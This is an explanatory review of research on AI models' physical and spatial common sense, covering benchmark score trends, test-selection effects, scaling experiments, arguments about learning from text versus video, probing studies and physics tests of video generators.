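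Wu and colleagues used another test for suppressed knowledge. When a model had noticed that a request was impossible but helped anyway, they asked it about the same fact without the original task. Each of the four models they re-tested gave a fully correct answer in more than 90% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. However, they only re-tested cases where the model had shown that it saw the problem. In another 31% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without any sign of noticing, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had the knowledge in those cases.

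Still, some of their other results fit a heuristic well. The models went wrong more often when a request contained more numbers that had no bearing on whether it was possible.

### What nobody wrote down

Karvonen attributes the machining failures to the models never having had the right data. Programmers and lawyers leave detailed records in code, version histories and contracts, but a machinist's finished part doesn't show how they chose the grip or what they changed when the tool began to vibrate. Machinists learn such things from mentors, because writing them all down would take too long.

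Models could learn from practice instead of written records, but Karvonen sees obstacles there too. Reinforcement learning needs a quick, automatic grade, and a badly applied waterproof coating may not cause rot for years. A single mistake can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade.

He also raises the main objection to his own argument, that developers could generate the data. Software can already simulate most operations in computer-controlled machining, so a model could practice on any number of virtual parts. AI systems that do AI research might also find ways to learn from fewer examples. However, simulations differ from reality, and many manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

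A simulator can also train a model only on what it includes. A model trained on MillBill's simulator, which leaves out clamps and bending, could keep making both mistakes Karvonen found.

Training on generated examples improves narrow skills, as it did with the virtual rooms and colored cubes. But training on SpaceCast-Bench barely improved scores on other spatial tests, and training on gears helped little with springs. If this holds in general, developers would need examples of nearly every kind of physical task, so the long-tail problem would remain.

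One gap in the data seems to have closed. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested 18 models on simple spatial relations, such as whether a dog was on or under a table, and all of them did poorly. One popular collection of captioned pictures contained little reliable information about where things were. Extra training on suitable examples was not enough to fix the models of that time, but GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models later scored close to perfect on the same test. It isn't clear whether better data, larger models or some other change caused the improvement.

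### Which cause fits which failure

A surface heuristic best explains the car wash mistake and similar errors in text. The models can usually state the fact they overlooked, and the mistake becomes more common as the misleading cue gets stronger. Missing knowledge can't explain that pattern, but it may explain some of Wu and colleagues' odder requests.

Models mostly recognize the objects in a picture but misread their position and orientation, even though this information often reaches the language part of the model intact. Such misreading probably also explains some robot failures, such as when a robot drives into a wall where the model expected a doorway.

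It is harder to show that a model can't work out how a scene would look after a change, because a model that misjudges the original scene will also get the result wrong. The best evidence comes from tasks without pictures. In FloorplanQA, GPT-4.1 was given exact coordinates and could run code, but it still seldom found a clear path through a room. In BuilderBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the position of every cube but tried to put one where another already was.

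Gemini's plan for the brass rod contained mistakes with different causes. Missing data explains well why it didn't think of the single deep pass. But Gemini also planned to drill into the steel block holding the rod, and a model doesn't need a mentor to learn that a drill can't pass through one. To avoid that mistake, Gemini had to keep track of which end of the rod was inside the block after the block turned. More writing about machining might teach a model to use the single pass without teaching it to avoid drilling into the block.

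## Are the gaps closing, and is scale what closes them?

Karvonen gave the brass rod task only to models from early 2025 or before, so his results can't show whether newer models would still drill into the block. Other testers have repeated their tests on successive generations of models, and most of those scores have risen quickly.

### Scores over time

The best score on SimpleBench, the set of everyday trick questions, has more than doubled in two years.

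| | Date | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% | 16.3% |

The last model's score comes from a copy of SimpleBench's leaderboard that the browser company Tabbit made on September 8, 2026. Tabbit says it could not recheck the figures later. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, almost level with Claude Fable 5.1. The nine people each answered 25 random questions. A score based on those 225 answers has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's score has one of 2.3 points, so the model's 2.9-point lead over people could be due to chance.

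The share of wrong answers fell at nearly the same rate in both periods, halving about every 11 months between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro and about every 12 months between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The gain in score shrank from 35 points to ten, but the later models had fewer mistakes left to correct.

In Blueprint-Bench 2, agents draw floor plans from photographs, a task on which people score 0.586. Andon Labs fitted a line to the record scores over time and found a gain of 0.04 a month. The line fits well (R² = 0.85), but record scores can only go up. Successive Claude Opus models have improved less steadily, with Opus 4.7 scoring 0.245, Opus 4.8 0.145, Opus 5 0.304 and Opus 5.5 0.512.

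Berman and colleagues combined most of their robot tests into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, released 11 months later. Some of the improvement seems to come from learning from earlier attempts. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempt, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were also better.

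In design, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than two months earlier.

### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that work like small video games without instructions. The player has a few controls and must find out what each one does, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with that baseline, so a model that tries everything at random does badly.

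When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified an action that rotates a container by its fourth step and one that pours paint by its sixth, but it never combined them to paint the target pattern.

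The models also mistook the puzzles for familiar games, such as Breakout or Tetris, and sometimes finished a level without working out how it worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one puzzle in 37 actions based on the mistaken rule that a click teleports its character. It got stuck on the second level, which depended on the real rule.

The Decoder reported that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that by mid-November the best models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

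The comparison with spring is not quite fair, because both the software and the scoring have changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original scoring baseline, the second-best person's number of actions, punished players for bad luck. ARC Prize has since loosened the baseline to the median among people who finished the level. Neither change can explain most of the rise, because even 62.7% is far above 0.43%, and the spring models usually failed to finish the levels.

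With OpenAI's software, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which is one requirement of the stronger standard of common sense.

However, success at abstract puzzles may not carry over to physical scenes. In these games the same action always has the same effect, and ARC Prize says they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world." GPT-6 Astra tracked the games in its own shorthand, which gave exact coordinates for each object and a list of moves, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and retracting another to length 2. It had no exact lengths for the photograph of the plough chains, which it misjudged on every attempt.

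GPT-6 Astra's other scores also show the difference. It scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and its Pro version found the rotated object in only 7.2% of cases on Same Space or Not. RoboQuest rewards exploration, as ARC-AGI-3 does, but none of the six models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in more than 24% of attempts.

### Does a new failure replace every old one?

People keep finding new failures even as scores rise. Models learned the answer to the car wash question within months, but in July 2026 they still often told people to walk across the street to have new tires put on their car. A sceptic can argue that this will go on indefinitely because the underlying weakness remains. On this view, developers fix the famous examples, or the examples enter the training data, and critics then find others.

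A test built from current failures will always show a gap, however rare the failures become. Suppose one model gets 10% of everyday questions wrong and its successor gets 1% wrong. To collect 100 questions that defeat the model, a tester has to try about 1,000 on the first and 10,000 on the second. Each model scores zero on the test built for it, although the second makes a tenth as many mistakes. To see that improvement, a reader would need to know how many questions the tester discarded.

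This affects real tests such as SimpleBench, whose website advertised it in September 2024 as a test on which people could score over 90% and frontier models less than 50%. Epoch AI's page on the test confirms that the designers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is an extreme case. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organizers rejected every question that a leading model could answer, and in early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. By September 2026, OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools.

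Choosing test questions because a model failed them can exaggerate progress too. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester may happen to see that failure and add the question to the test. The next model will probably answer it correctly even if it is no better.

Still, selection can't explain every gap. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic test from child psychology. In one video, someone pours water into a glass of a different shape, and the model must say whether the amount has stayed the same. In a matching video, the amount does change. The tasks existed long before the models, so nobody chose them on the grounds that models fail them.

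Six people answered 98% of a sample of these questions correctly. The best of 112 models scored about 69%, and guessing would score 33%. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, which suggests that many defaulted to answering "the same". Most models (82 of 112) got both videos in a pair right less than 10% of the time. These results date from March 2026 at the latest, so they don't cover the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3.

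A better test could settle whether failures are really becoming rarer. Its designers would list everyday situations and draw questions from the list at random, without first checking whether models fail them. They would keep the questions private and unchanged, and give them to each new model under the same conditions. A large group of people would answer them too. The error rate on this test would fall from one generation of models to the next if failures are becoming rarer, whereas if developers are only fixing known examples, scores would rise on public questions and stay flat on this test.

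The test would have to be large, because distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 2,400 questions. SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private, but the questions are few and not a random sample. Blueprint-Bench 2 uses the same task for every apartment, which leaves less room to pick out questions that models fail. The steady gains on it support the view that models really are improving.

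### Separating scale from other changes

Scale means more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training data and more computing power. The score histories can't show how much of the improvement came from scale, because over the same period developers also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and better image input, and sometimes trained models on tasks similar to the tests. Laboratories do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, so outsiders can't separate these causes for those models.

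Older models' scores on SimpleBench allow a rough comparison between the effects of size and of training models to reason. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the same base model as V3. The two are the same size, but R1 scored 30.9% and V3 scored 18.9%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but scored only 3 points higher, which could be due to chance. Size may have helped OpenAI's models more. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI then called its largest chat model, scored 34.5%, almost twice GPT-4o's score. But o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, had scored 41.7% five months earlier.

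A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the software around it. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with OpenAI's. With its reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two systems from May 2026 that scored 38% and 63%, at a time when models by themselves scored under 1%. Both played only the public games, which the systems' designers could study in advance.

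Size may matter on the same test too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72%, and nine days later Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, scored 3%. Anthropic may also have trained the two models differently.

Longer reasoning helps most when a model doesn't have to interpret a picture. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested open Qwen 3 models on pathfinding puzzles. When the models chose one move at a time, a 53-fold increase in size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, raised accuracy about fourfold, from 2.6% to 10.6%. Extended reasoning helped about as much, making the larger models three to five times as accurate.

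Step-by-step reasoning can make models less accurate on spatial questions about pictures. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) gave models 13 tests of spatial reasoning, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction lowered accuracy by about 3% on average, though the difference for GPT-5 was less than one point. The researchers then replaced the pictures with plain gray ones and added the correct answer, "Cannot determine", to the options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, chose it 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% of the time when it reasoned first. Another model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, wrote in its reasoning that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the gray image.

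### Experiments that change only size or data

The cleanest evidence about scale comes from researchers who train their own models. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes from scratch on the same data. At each size, they trained one model on text and pictures and another on the same text with blank padding in place of every picture. They gave every model 15 spatial tests in text, with questions about positions, routes and stacks of blocks.

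| What increased | Trained with pictures | Trained with blank padding |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from 71 million to 3 billion | 15.4% to 44.3% | 15.1% to 39.9% |
| Training data, from 25 to 325 billion tokens | 22.6% to 44.3% | 20.8% to 39.9% |

Scale improved spatial reasoning a good deal, even in models trained without pictures. In models trained with pictures, each doubling of model size or data added an average of five or six points. At the largest size, pictures added another four points, mainly on tasks that require keeping track of where things are.

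Some abilities appeared only in larger models. Among models trained on pictures, none with up to 590 million parameters ever successfully planned how to build a tower from five to 12 blocks. The model with 874 million parameters succeeded 0.8% of the time, and the one with 3 billion succeeded 16.6% of the time. Even the largest model often tried to pick up a block that had another on top of it. All of these models are very small by current standards, so it isn't clear how far the success rate would keep rising with size.

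Scale helped much less in an experiment that relied on captioned pictures. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The versions differed in size and were trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned pictures. Counting improved with scale, but neither larger models nor more data improved results when the task was to identify whether one household object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. On this task, the five types of OpenCLIP model scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and one of the smallest did best.

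The researchers attribute the difference to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out the obvious. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in the largest collection describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". More captions of the same kind would therefore add few examples of spatial relations, though people do include these details when asked. Qwen2-VL, an open model with only 7 billion parameters and a different mix of training data, scored 98.3% on the same pictures. Scale evidently helps a model learn what its data contains, and ordinary text describes positions and routes more often than captions do.

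A larger model can also be worse at a particular task. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models from four families, with reasoning switched off. Larger models usually did better overall, but in 375 of 10,434 comparisons between two models on a single type of question, the smaller model got at least five more questions right. This happened most often on BLINK, a visual perception test that often uses several images. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 84% of BLINK's jigsaw questions right, 22 percentage points more than the 32-billion-parameter version.

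Some of the 375 cases must be due to chance, since only about a third would pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Developers may also train the larger and smaller models in a family differently. The jigsaw result is harder to dismiss, because the smaller of two Molmo models also beat the larger by 21 points.

Training on suitable data can make up for a model's smaller size, up to a point. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, after training on a large collection of spatial examples, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5 at working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint. A version with 2 billion parameters did much worse than the larger one, and the researchers suspect that it was too small to learn the skill.

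*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) found that the returns from such data can diminish quickly, especially on tasks that require imagining a change of position. The kind of data also matters. *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (2025) kept model size fixed and found that the gains from still images leveled off, while those from a mixture of images and video continued.

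More video is not always enough, however. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compared models that learn from video alone. One was trained on a few hundred hours of video, and a larger one on more than 10,000 times as much data. They scored 50% and 52% on tests of intuitive physics, where guessing would score 50%. These models aren't trained on language, so the result doesn't apply directly to frontier models. But it is evidence against the idea that simply adding more video would teach a model the physical facts that people leave out of captions.

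## Is there a basic limit to what a system trained on language can learn?

Captions leave out what anyone looking at the picture can see. According to a long-running argument, all writing has a similar gap, so no amount of it can teach a system common sense about the physical world. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Common sense about the physical world requires a world model, which can predict what happens when something moves, falls or gets pushed.
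2. Text leaves out what everyone already knows about the physical world.
3. A system that only learns to predict text therefore can't acquire that world model.

The conclusion follows only if a system can't work out the missing facts from what people do write. Few people write that glass is hard and brittle, but many stories mention glasses that break on the floor and cut someone's hand. Much of the dispute is about how much a system can learn by combining such clues.

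### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded a company to build world models. In an interview in January 2022, he described someone pushing a table with an object, such as a phone, on it. Everybody knows the object moves with the table. LeCun believed that no text explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

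LeCun supports the argument with a calculation quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. A person would need 400,000 years to read the text that a language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte per second. That makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. By these figures, a child sees about as much data in four years as a person could read in 400,000. LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by predicting what they will see, and especially the results of their own actions.

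Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded the startup World Labs, emphasizes spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes an essay in which she writes that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn those of space and time. One of her examples is how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. She and LeCun run companies that build world models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

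Marcus and Davis think the missing ingredient is explicit reasoning about objects that have properties, interact in space and persist over time, and that more sensory data alone would not provide it. They describe videos made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as closer to collages than to the output of a game engine, because the system produces a stream of images without dividing the scene into objects. They also doubt that a physics simulator would be enough. By their account, simulation works well only when the task is to predict something, the physical model is accurate, the exact shapes and positions are known, and a precise prediction is useful. A person, by contrast, knows that soup will stay in a closed container without knowing the exact shape of either.

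The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, but it has never seen anything they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It manages small talk, but when the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

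The remedy depends on which of these versions is right. If LeCun and Fei-Fei Li are right, models trained on enough video or interaction should do better than models trained on text, but if Marcus and Davis are, models trained that way will have many of the same faults. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on text alone.

### Can a model learn what nobody wrote down?

LeCun's prediction about the table failed quickly. By 2023, chatbots could say that the phone would move with the table. They didn't need a text about phones and tables, because people write about waiters carrying drinks on trays and trucks carrying furniture, and these cases follow the same rule. *Language writ large* accepts that language models have no sensory grounding of their own, but suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints built into language that show up when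 a system learns from enough text.

But a model can know this rule and still not apply it. In the tests on photographs of rooms, the models that left out the computer mouse on a moved table failed at almost exactly LeCun's example, although one model could usually say what would move when asked directly. LeCun's prediction was wrong about what text can teach, but models that have learned the fact can still make the mistake he described.

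The calculation about the four-year-old also proves less than it seems to. It counts bytes, but most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before, whereas a paragraph of text seldom repeats the last one. Blind people also acquire common sense without any of this visual data. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies which found that people born with little or no sight can have much the same concepts of color as sighted people. This shows that common sense doesn't depend on sight, but it doesn't show that language is enough, because blind people can still touch things and move around.

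The octopus example has also become dated. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which produced nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while these chatbots were trained on vastly more text, including a good deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice still means nothing to the system that produces it. No test of answers alone could refute that, so it is a separate claim from saying that such a system will lack common sense.

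*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests testing whether grounding matters by comparing the concepts of a text-only system with those of a grounded one. If researchers can't measure any difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for those concepts.

### How people and models rate 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, with people as the grounded system. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is, don't refer to a particular sense or action. Six concern the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it, and five concern movements of body parts such as the hands or torso.

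People don't fully agree on these ratings, so the researchers compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
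| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second premise predicts this pattern. The models did best on qualities that people often put into words and worst on bodily movement, which people seldom describe. GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, was also trained on pictures, and its lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely associated with vision. That association accounted for 70% of the variation in its lead. Gemini was also trained on pictures, but it didn't match people on any of the sensory or action scales. The association with vision accounted for only 26% of the variation in its lead over PaLM, a text-only model from the same company.

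All four models are several generations old, and the ratings are only loosely related to common sense. For example, a person can know that a clamp will block a drill without having an opinion about how much they experience "clamp" through their torso.

A follow-up suggests that extra training can narrow the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and tested it on English words. They measured how well the model's ratings reproduced the similarities between words found in people's ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. Training on English ratings raised the match from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorized how to rate particular English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match on actions also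 rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

This training gave the model only numbers that people had written down, not new senses. Text can therefore convey the missing information if someone supplies it. This counts against the claim that a language-trained system can't learn such things, but it supports the second premise, since ordinary text evidently hadn't supplied enough. The improvement also depended on the format of the training material. When the researchers used questions and answers, the model's ratings improved much less, and on five of the 11 sensory and action scales they were no better than before.

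### Building a scene from a description

Ratings of single words are weak evidence of whether a model can represent a whole scene. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 simulated homes, written in eight languages. Their benchmark, MentalMap, has six levels. The first three cover facts about objects and the relations between them. The fourth covers how the scene looks from another viewpoint or after a turn, and the fifth covers what has changed after one or more events, such as someone moving an object. In the sixth, the model must produce a structured list of the objects and how they are connected.

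Scores fell sharply when the viewpoint changed. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simplest questions right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. In every language, every model lost more than half of its score on simple facts when the viewpoint changed, except one very small model that also struggled with simple facts. Scores then partly recovered. Averaged over the eight languages, GPT-4o scored 29% on viewpoints, 40% on events and 74% on the structured list. Keeping track of events was therefore hard, but turning the scene caused the largest drop. GPT-6 Astra Pro had similar trouble with turned objects in pictures.

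This supports the argument from language less than it first seems to, because people also did badly on the questions. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of them to at least three native speakers of each language, who had to answer from the text without taking notes. The speakers scored 0% on viewpoints in all eight languages and 41% on events. They had world models and a lifetime of sensory experience, but did worse than GPT-4o on viewpoints.

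The human score of zero is less clear than it looks, because the groups were very small and skipped questions counted as wrong. Some people may have given up on questions they could have answered with paper and patience. Pan and colleagues think people ran out of working memory. The models may have failed for a different reason, since a model can refer back to every word of the description while it answers. Step-by-step reasoning, which works somewhat like taking notes, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score in English from 10% to 43% under one set of conditions, but it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 16 points.

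MentalMap is therefore good evidence that text is an awkward medium for this task, but weak evidence that language-trained systems lack something people have. The strongest commercial models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also well behind the frontier by late 2026.

### Maps inside the network

A model may represent space internally even if it answers spatial questions poorly. Researchers test for this by probing, as in the experiment with colored cubes. They train a simple program to predict a fact, such as an object's position, from the numbers inside the model. If the program also succeeds on new examples, those numbers must contain information about that fact.

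In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and found that a simple probe could estimate each place's latitude and longitude. The models had learned from text alone, so predicting text can produce something like a map. But people write a great deal about where cities are, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn the things people leave unsaid.

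*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) probed small Qwen and Llama models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. One gave relations such as "A is left of B" and asked about two objects that the text hadn't compared directly. Another gave a series of turns and asked which way the traveler was facing. The third gave a series of moves and asked for the final position.

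R² measures a probe's success. It is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if it is always exactly right. In one Qwen model, R² reached about 0.37 for relations and 0.40 for positions. Both peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply toward the final ones, which produce the answer. R² stayed near zero for the direction of travel. The model seems to represent roughly where things are, lose much of that information before answering, and barely represent which way it is facing.

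A model can encode a fact without using it. To test whether this model used the positions it encoded, An and colleagues replaced some of its internal numbers with numbers from a different series of moves. The model's answers shifted toward the end point of the other series, so the encoded positions did influence them. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and almost absent in the last ones.

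Llama's answers didn't reflect the information inside it. Its probe scores for relations and positions, 0.38 and 0.39, were about the same as Qwen's, but it answered only 4% and 2% of the English questions correctly, while Qwen answered 49% and 62%. These are multiple-choice questions, so Llama did far worse than guessing, probably because it failed to give its answers in the required form.

The models had to answer without reasoning tokens, and An and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes these representations more stable. A frontier model can write down a position before losing track of it, as GPT-6 Astra did by listing coordinates in ARC-AGI-3. The study therefore doesn't establish a limit on what larger models can do when they reason. But it makes the simplest form of the argument hard to defend, because even small language-trained systems represent and use some spatial facts.

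### What remains once models also see

Bender and Koller's argument depends on a system learning only from text, but frontier models now also learn from images, often from video, and from practice on tasks. This also weakens LeCun's and Fei-Fei Li's versions of the argument, though they can reply that captioned pictures and coding exercises don't give a model the kind of experience a child gets from pushing a table as well as seeing it move. In the Associated Press story republished by ABC News, Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting the next word, because it involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup.

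Training a model on both pictures and text also doesn't guarantee that it combines what it learns from each. *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) examines the model Cosmos3-Super, in which one part with about 31 billion parameters processes text and images, and another part of the same size generates video. The two parts share only 1.6 billion parameters, although each can use the other's intermediate results. Such a model could describe a bounce correctly in text but show it incorrectly in video, or the reverse.

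Frontier models' results fit Marcus and Davis's version better than the claim that models just need more visual data. GPT-6 Astra was trained on images and still scored about 40 points below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Other failures don't involve vision. Claude Opus 4.6 had the exact position of every block and still tried to put one where another already was. Training on more images might help with the first problem, but it is hard to see how it would fix the second.

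Marcus and Davis are less convincing when they say current methods can't produce reasoning about objects. A model that keeps an accurate list of objects and their coordinates through an unfamiliar game is reasoning about things that persist in time. GPT-6 Astra does this well when the objects are simple and it can locate them exactly, but we don't yet know whether it can do the same for a real kitchen.

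### Does learning from video do better?

If the problem is that text leaves out the obvious, a system trained on video should have an advantage, because a camera records the obvious too. But LeCun told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that learning by prediction had turned out to be much harder from video than from text. Researchers can test what training on video achieves by studying video generators, which learn from enormous collections of clips.

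In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) had such systems make videos showing what happens when someone tries to do a job with an unusual tool. Each of the 80 jobs comes with the usual tool, two odd tools that would work and two that wouldn't. For example, a coin can turn a screw and a heavy book can crack a walnut, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Judges marked each video against a checklist that included whether the object ended up in the right state.

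Human judges scored Sora 2 at 72% with the usual tools, 49% with unusual tools that would work and 45% with tools that could not work. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 80%, 47% and 42% respectively. In some failures, a walnut cracked before anything pressed on it, or a book used as a hammer went soft as it moved. Telling Sora 2 the correct outcome in advance hardly changed its scores. The researchers conclude that the systems have learned familiar combinations, such as a hammer and a nail, more than the properties that make a hammer work.

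The scores exaggerate the physical part of the problem. On a separate checklist of whether the right tool and objects were present and looked right, Sora 2's score fell from 83% to 53% and 48%. A video can't show what would happen with a tool that is missing or has turned into something else. Still, the failures resemble the car wash mistake, in which models also give the familiar answer instead of one that fits the situation described. Video has a reporting bias, as text does, because people rarely film or write about someone trying to cut a carrot with a sponge.

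In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the motion in generated videos instead of relying on judges to say whether it looked right. They gave eight video models the first frame and a description of each of 40 simple experiments, and had every model make four videos per experiment. A program then tracked the objects and tested whether they obeyed the relevant physical law.

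Many of the tests use ratios, so the program doesn't need to know the scale of the picture. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed v, it rises to v²/4g and lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its maximum height is therefore a quarter of the distance it travels, at any speed. A dropped ball falls four times as far in two seconds as in one.

The score for each video is

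S = 0.15C + 0.85P

where C, out of 100, measures whether the objects stay consistent and visible, and P, also out of 100, measures how well they obey the law. If C is below 80, P counts as zero. A video that looks flawless but gets the physics entirely wrong scores 15.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average score, 57.8. Cosmos3-Super scored 42.5, and the weakest model scored 18.8. The table shows how much the results varied between experiments.

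| Experiment | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| A ball falling freely | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| A ball thrown through the air | 39.0 | 17.7 |
| A collision between two equal masses | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| The water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 14.3 |

All the videos of the falling ball passed the consistency test, so C was between 80 and 100. This means that P averaged only about 14 to 17. The balls looked right but didn't fall as real ones would. However, every model showed water at the same level in connected vessels, perhaps because that requires one familiar final state and no exact timing.

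This tests physics more than common sense. Few adults could predict that the water level drops when floating ice with a stone inside it melts, and all eight models scored zero for physics on that experiment. Most people also wouldn't notice a ball that speeds up slightly too slowly. When people compared pairs of these videos, two people gave the same verdict only 59% of the time, and the program matched the majority verdict 53% of the time. None of the eight models is from OpenAI or Google.

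But the test does undermine the idea that watching the world is enough to learn how it works. Videos of falling objects are common, yet none of the models learned to reproduce the motion accurately. Gao and colleagues checked their scoring program on 480 animations in which each position was calculated from the law of free fall, and these averaged 97.5 for physics. Frontier language models have learned that law from text and can write code to produce such animations, so in this case the written rule is more useful than video.

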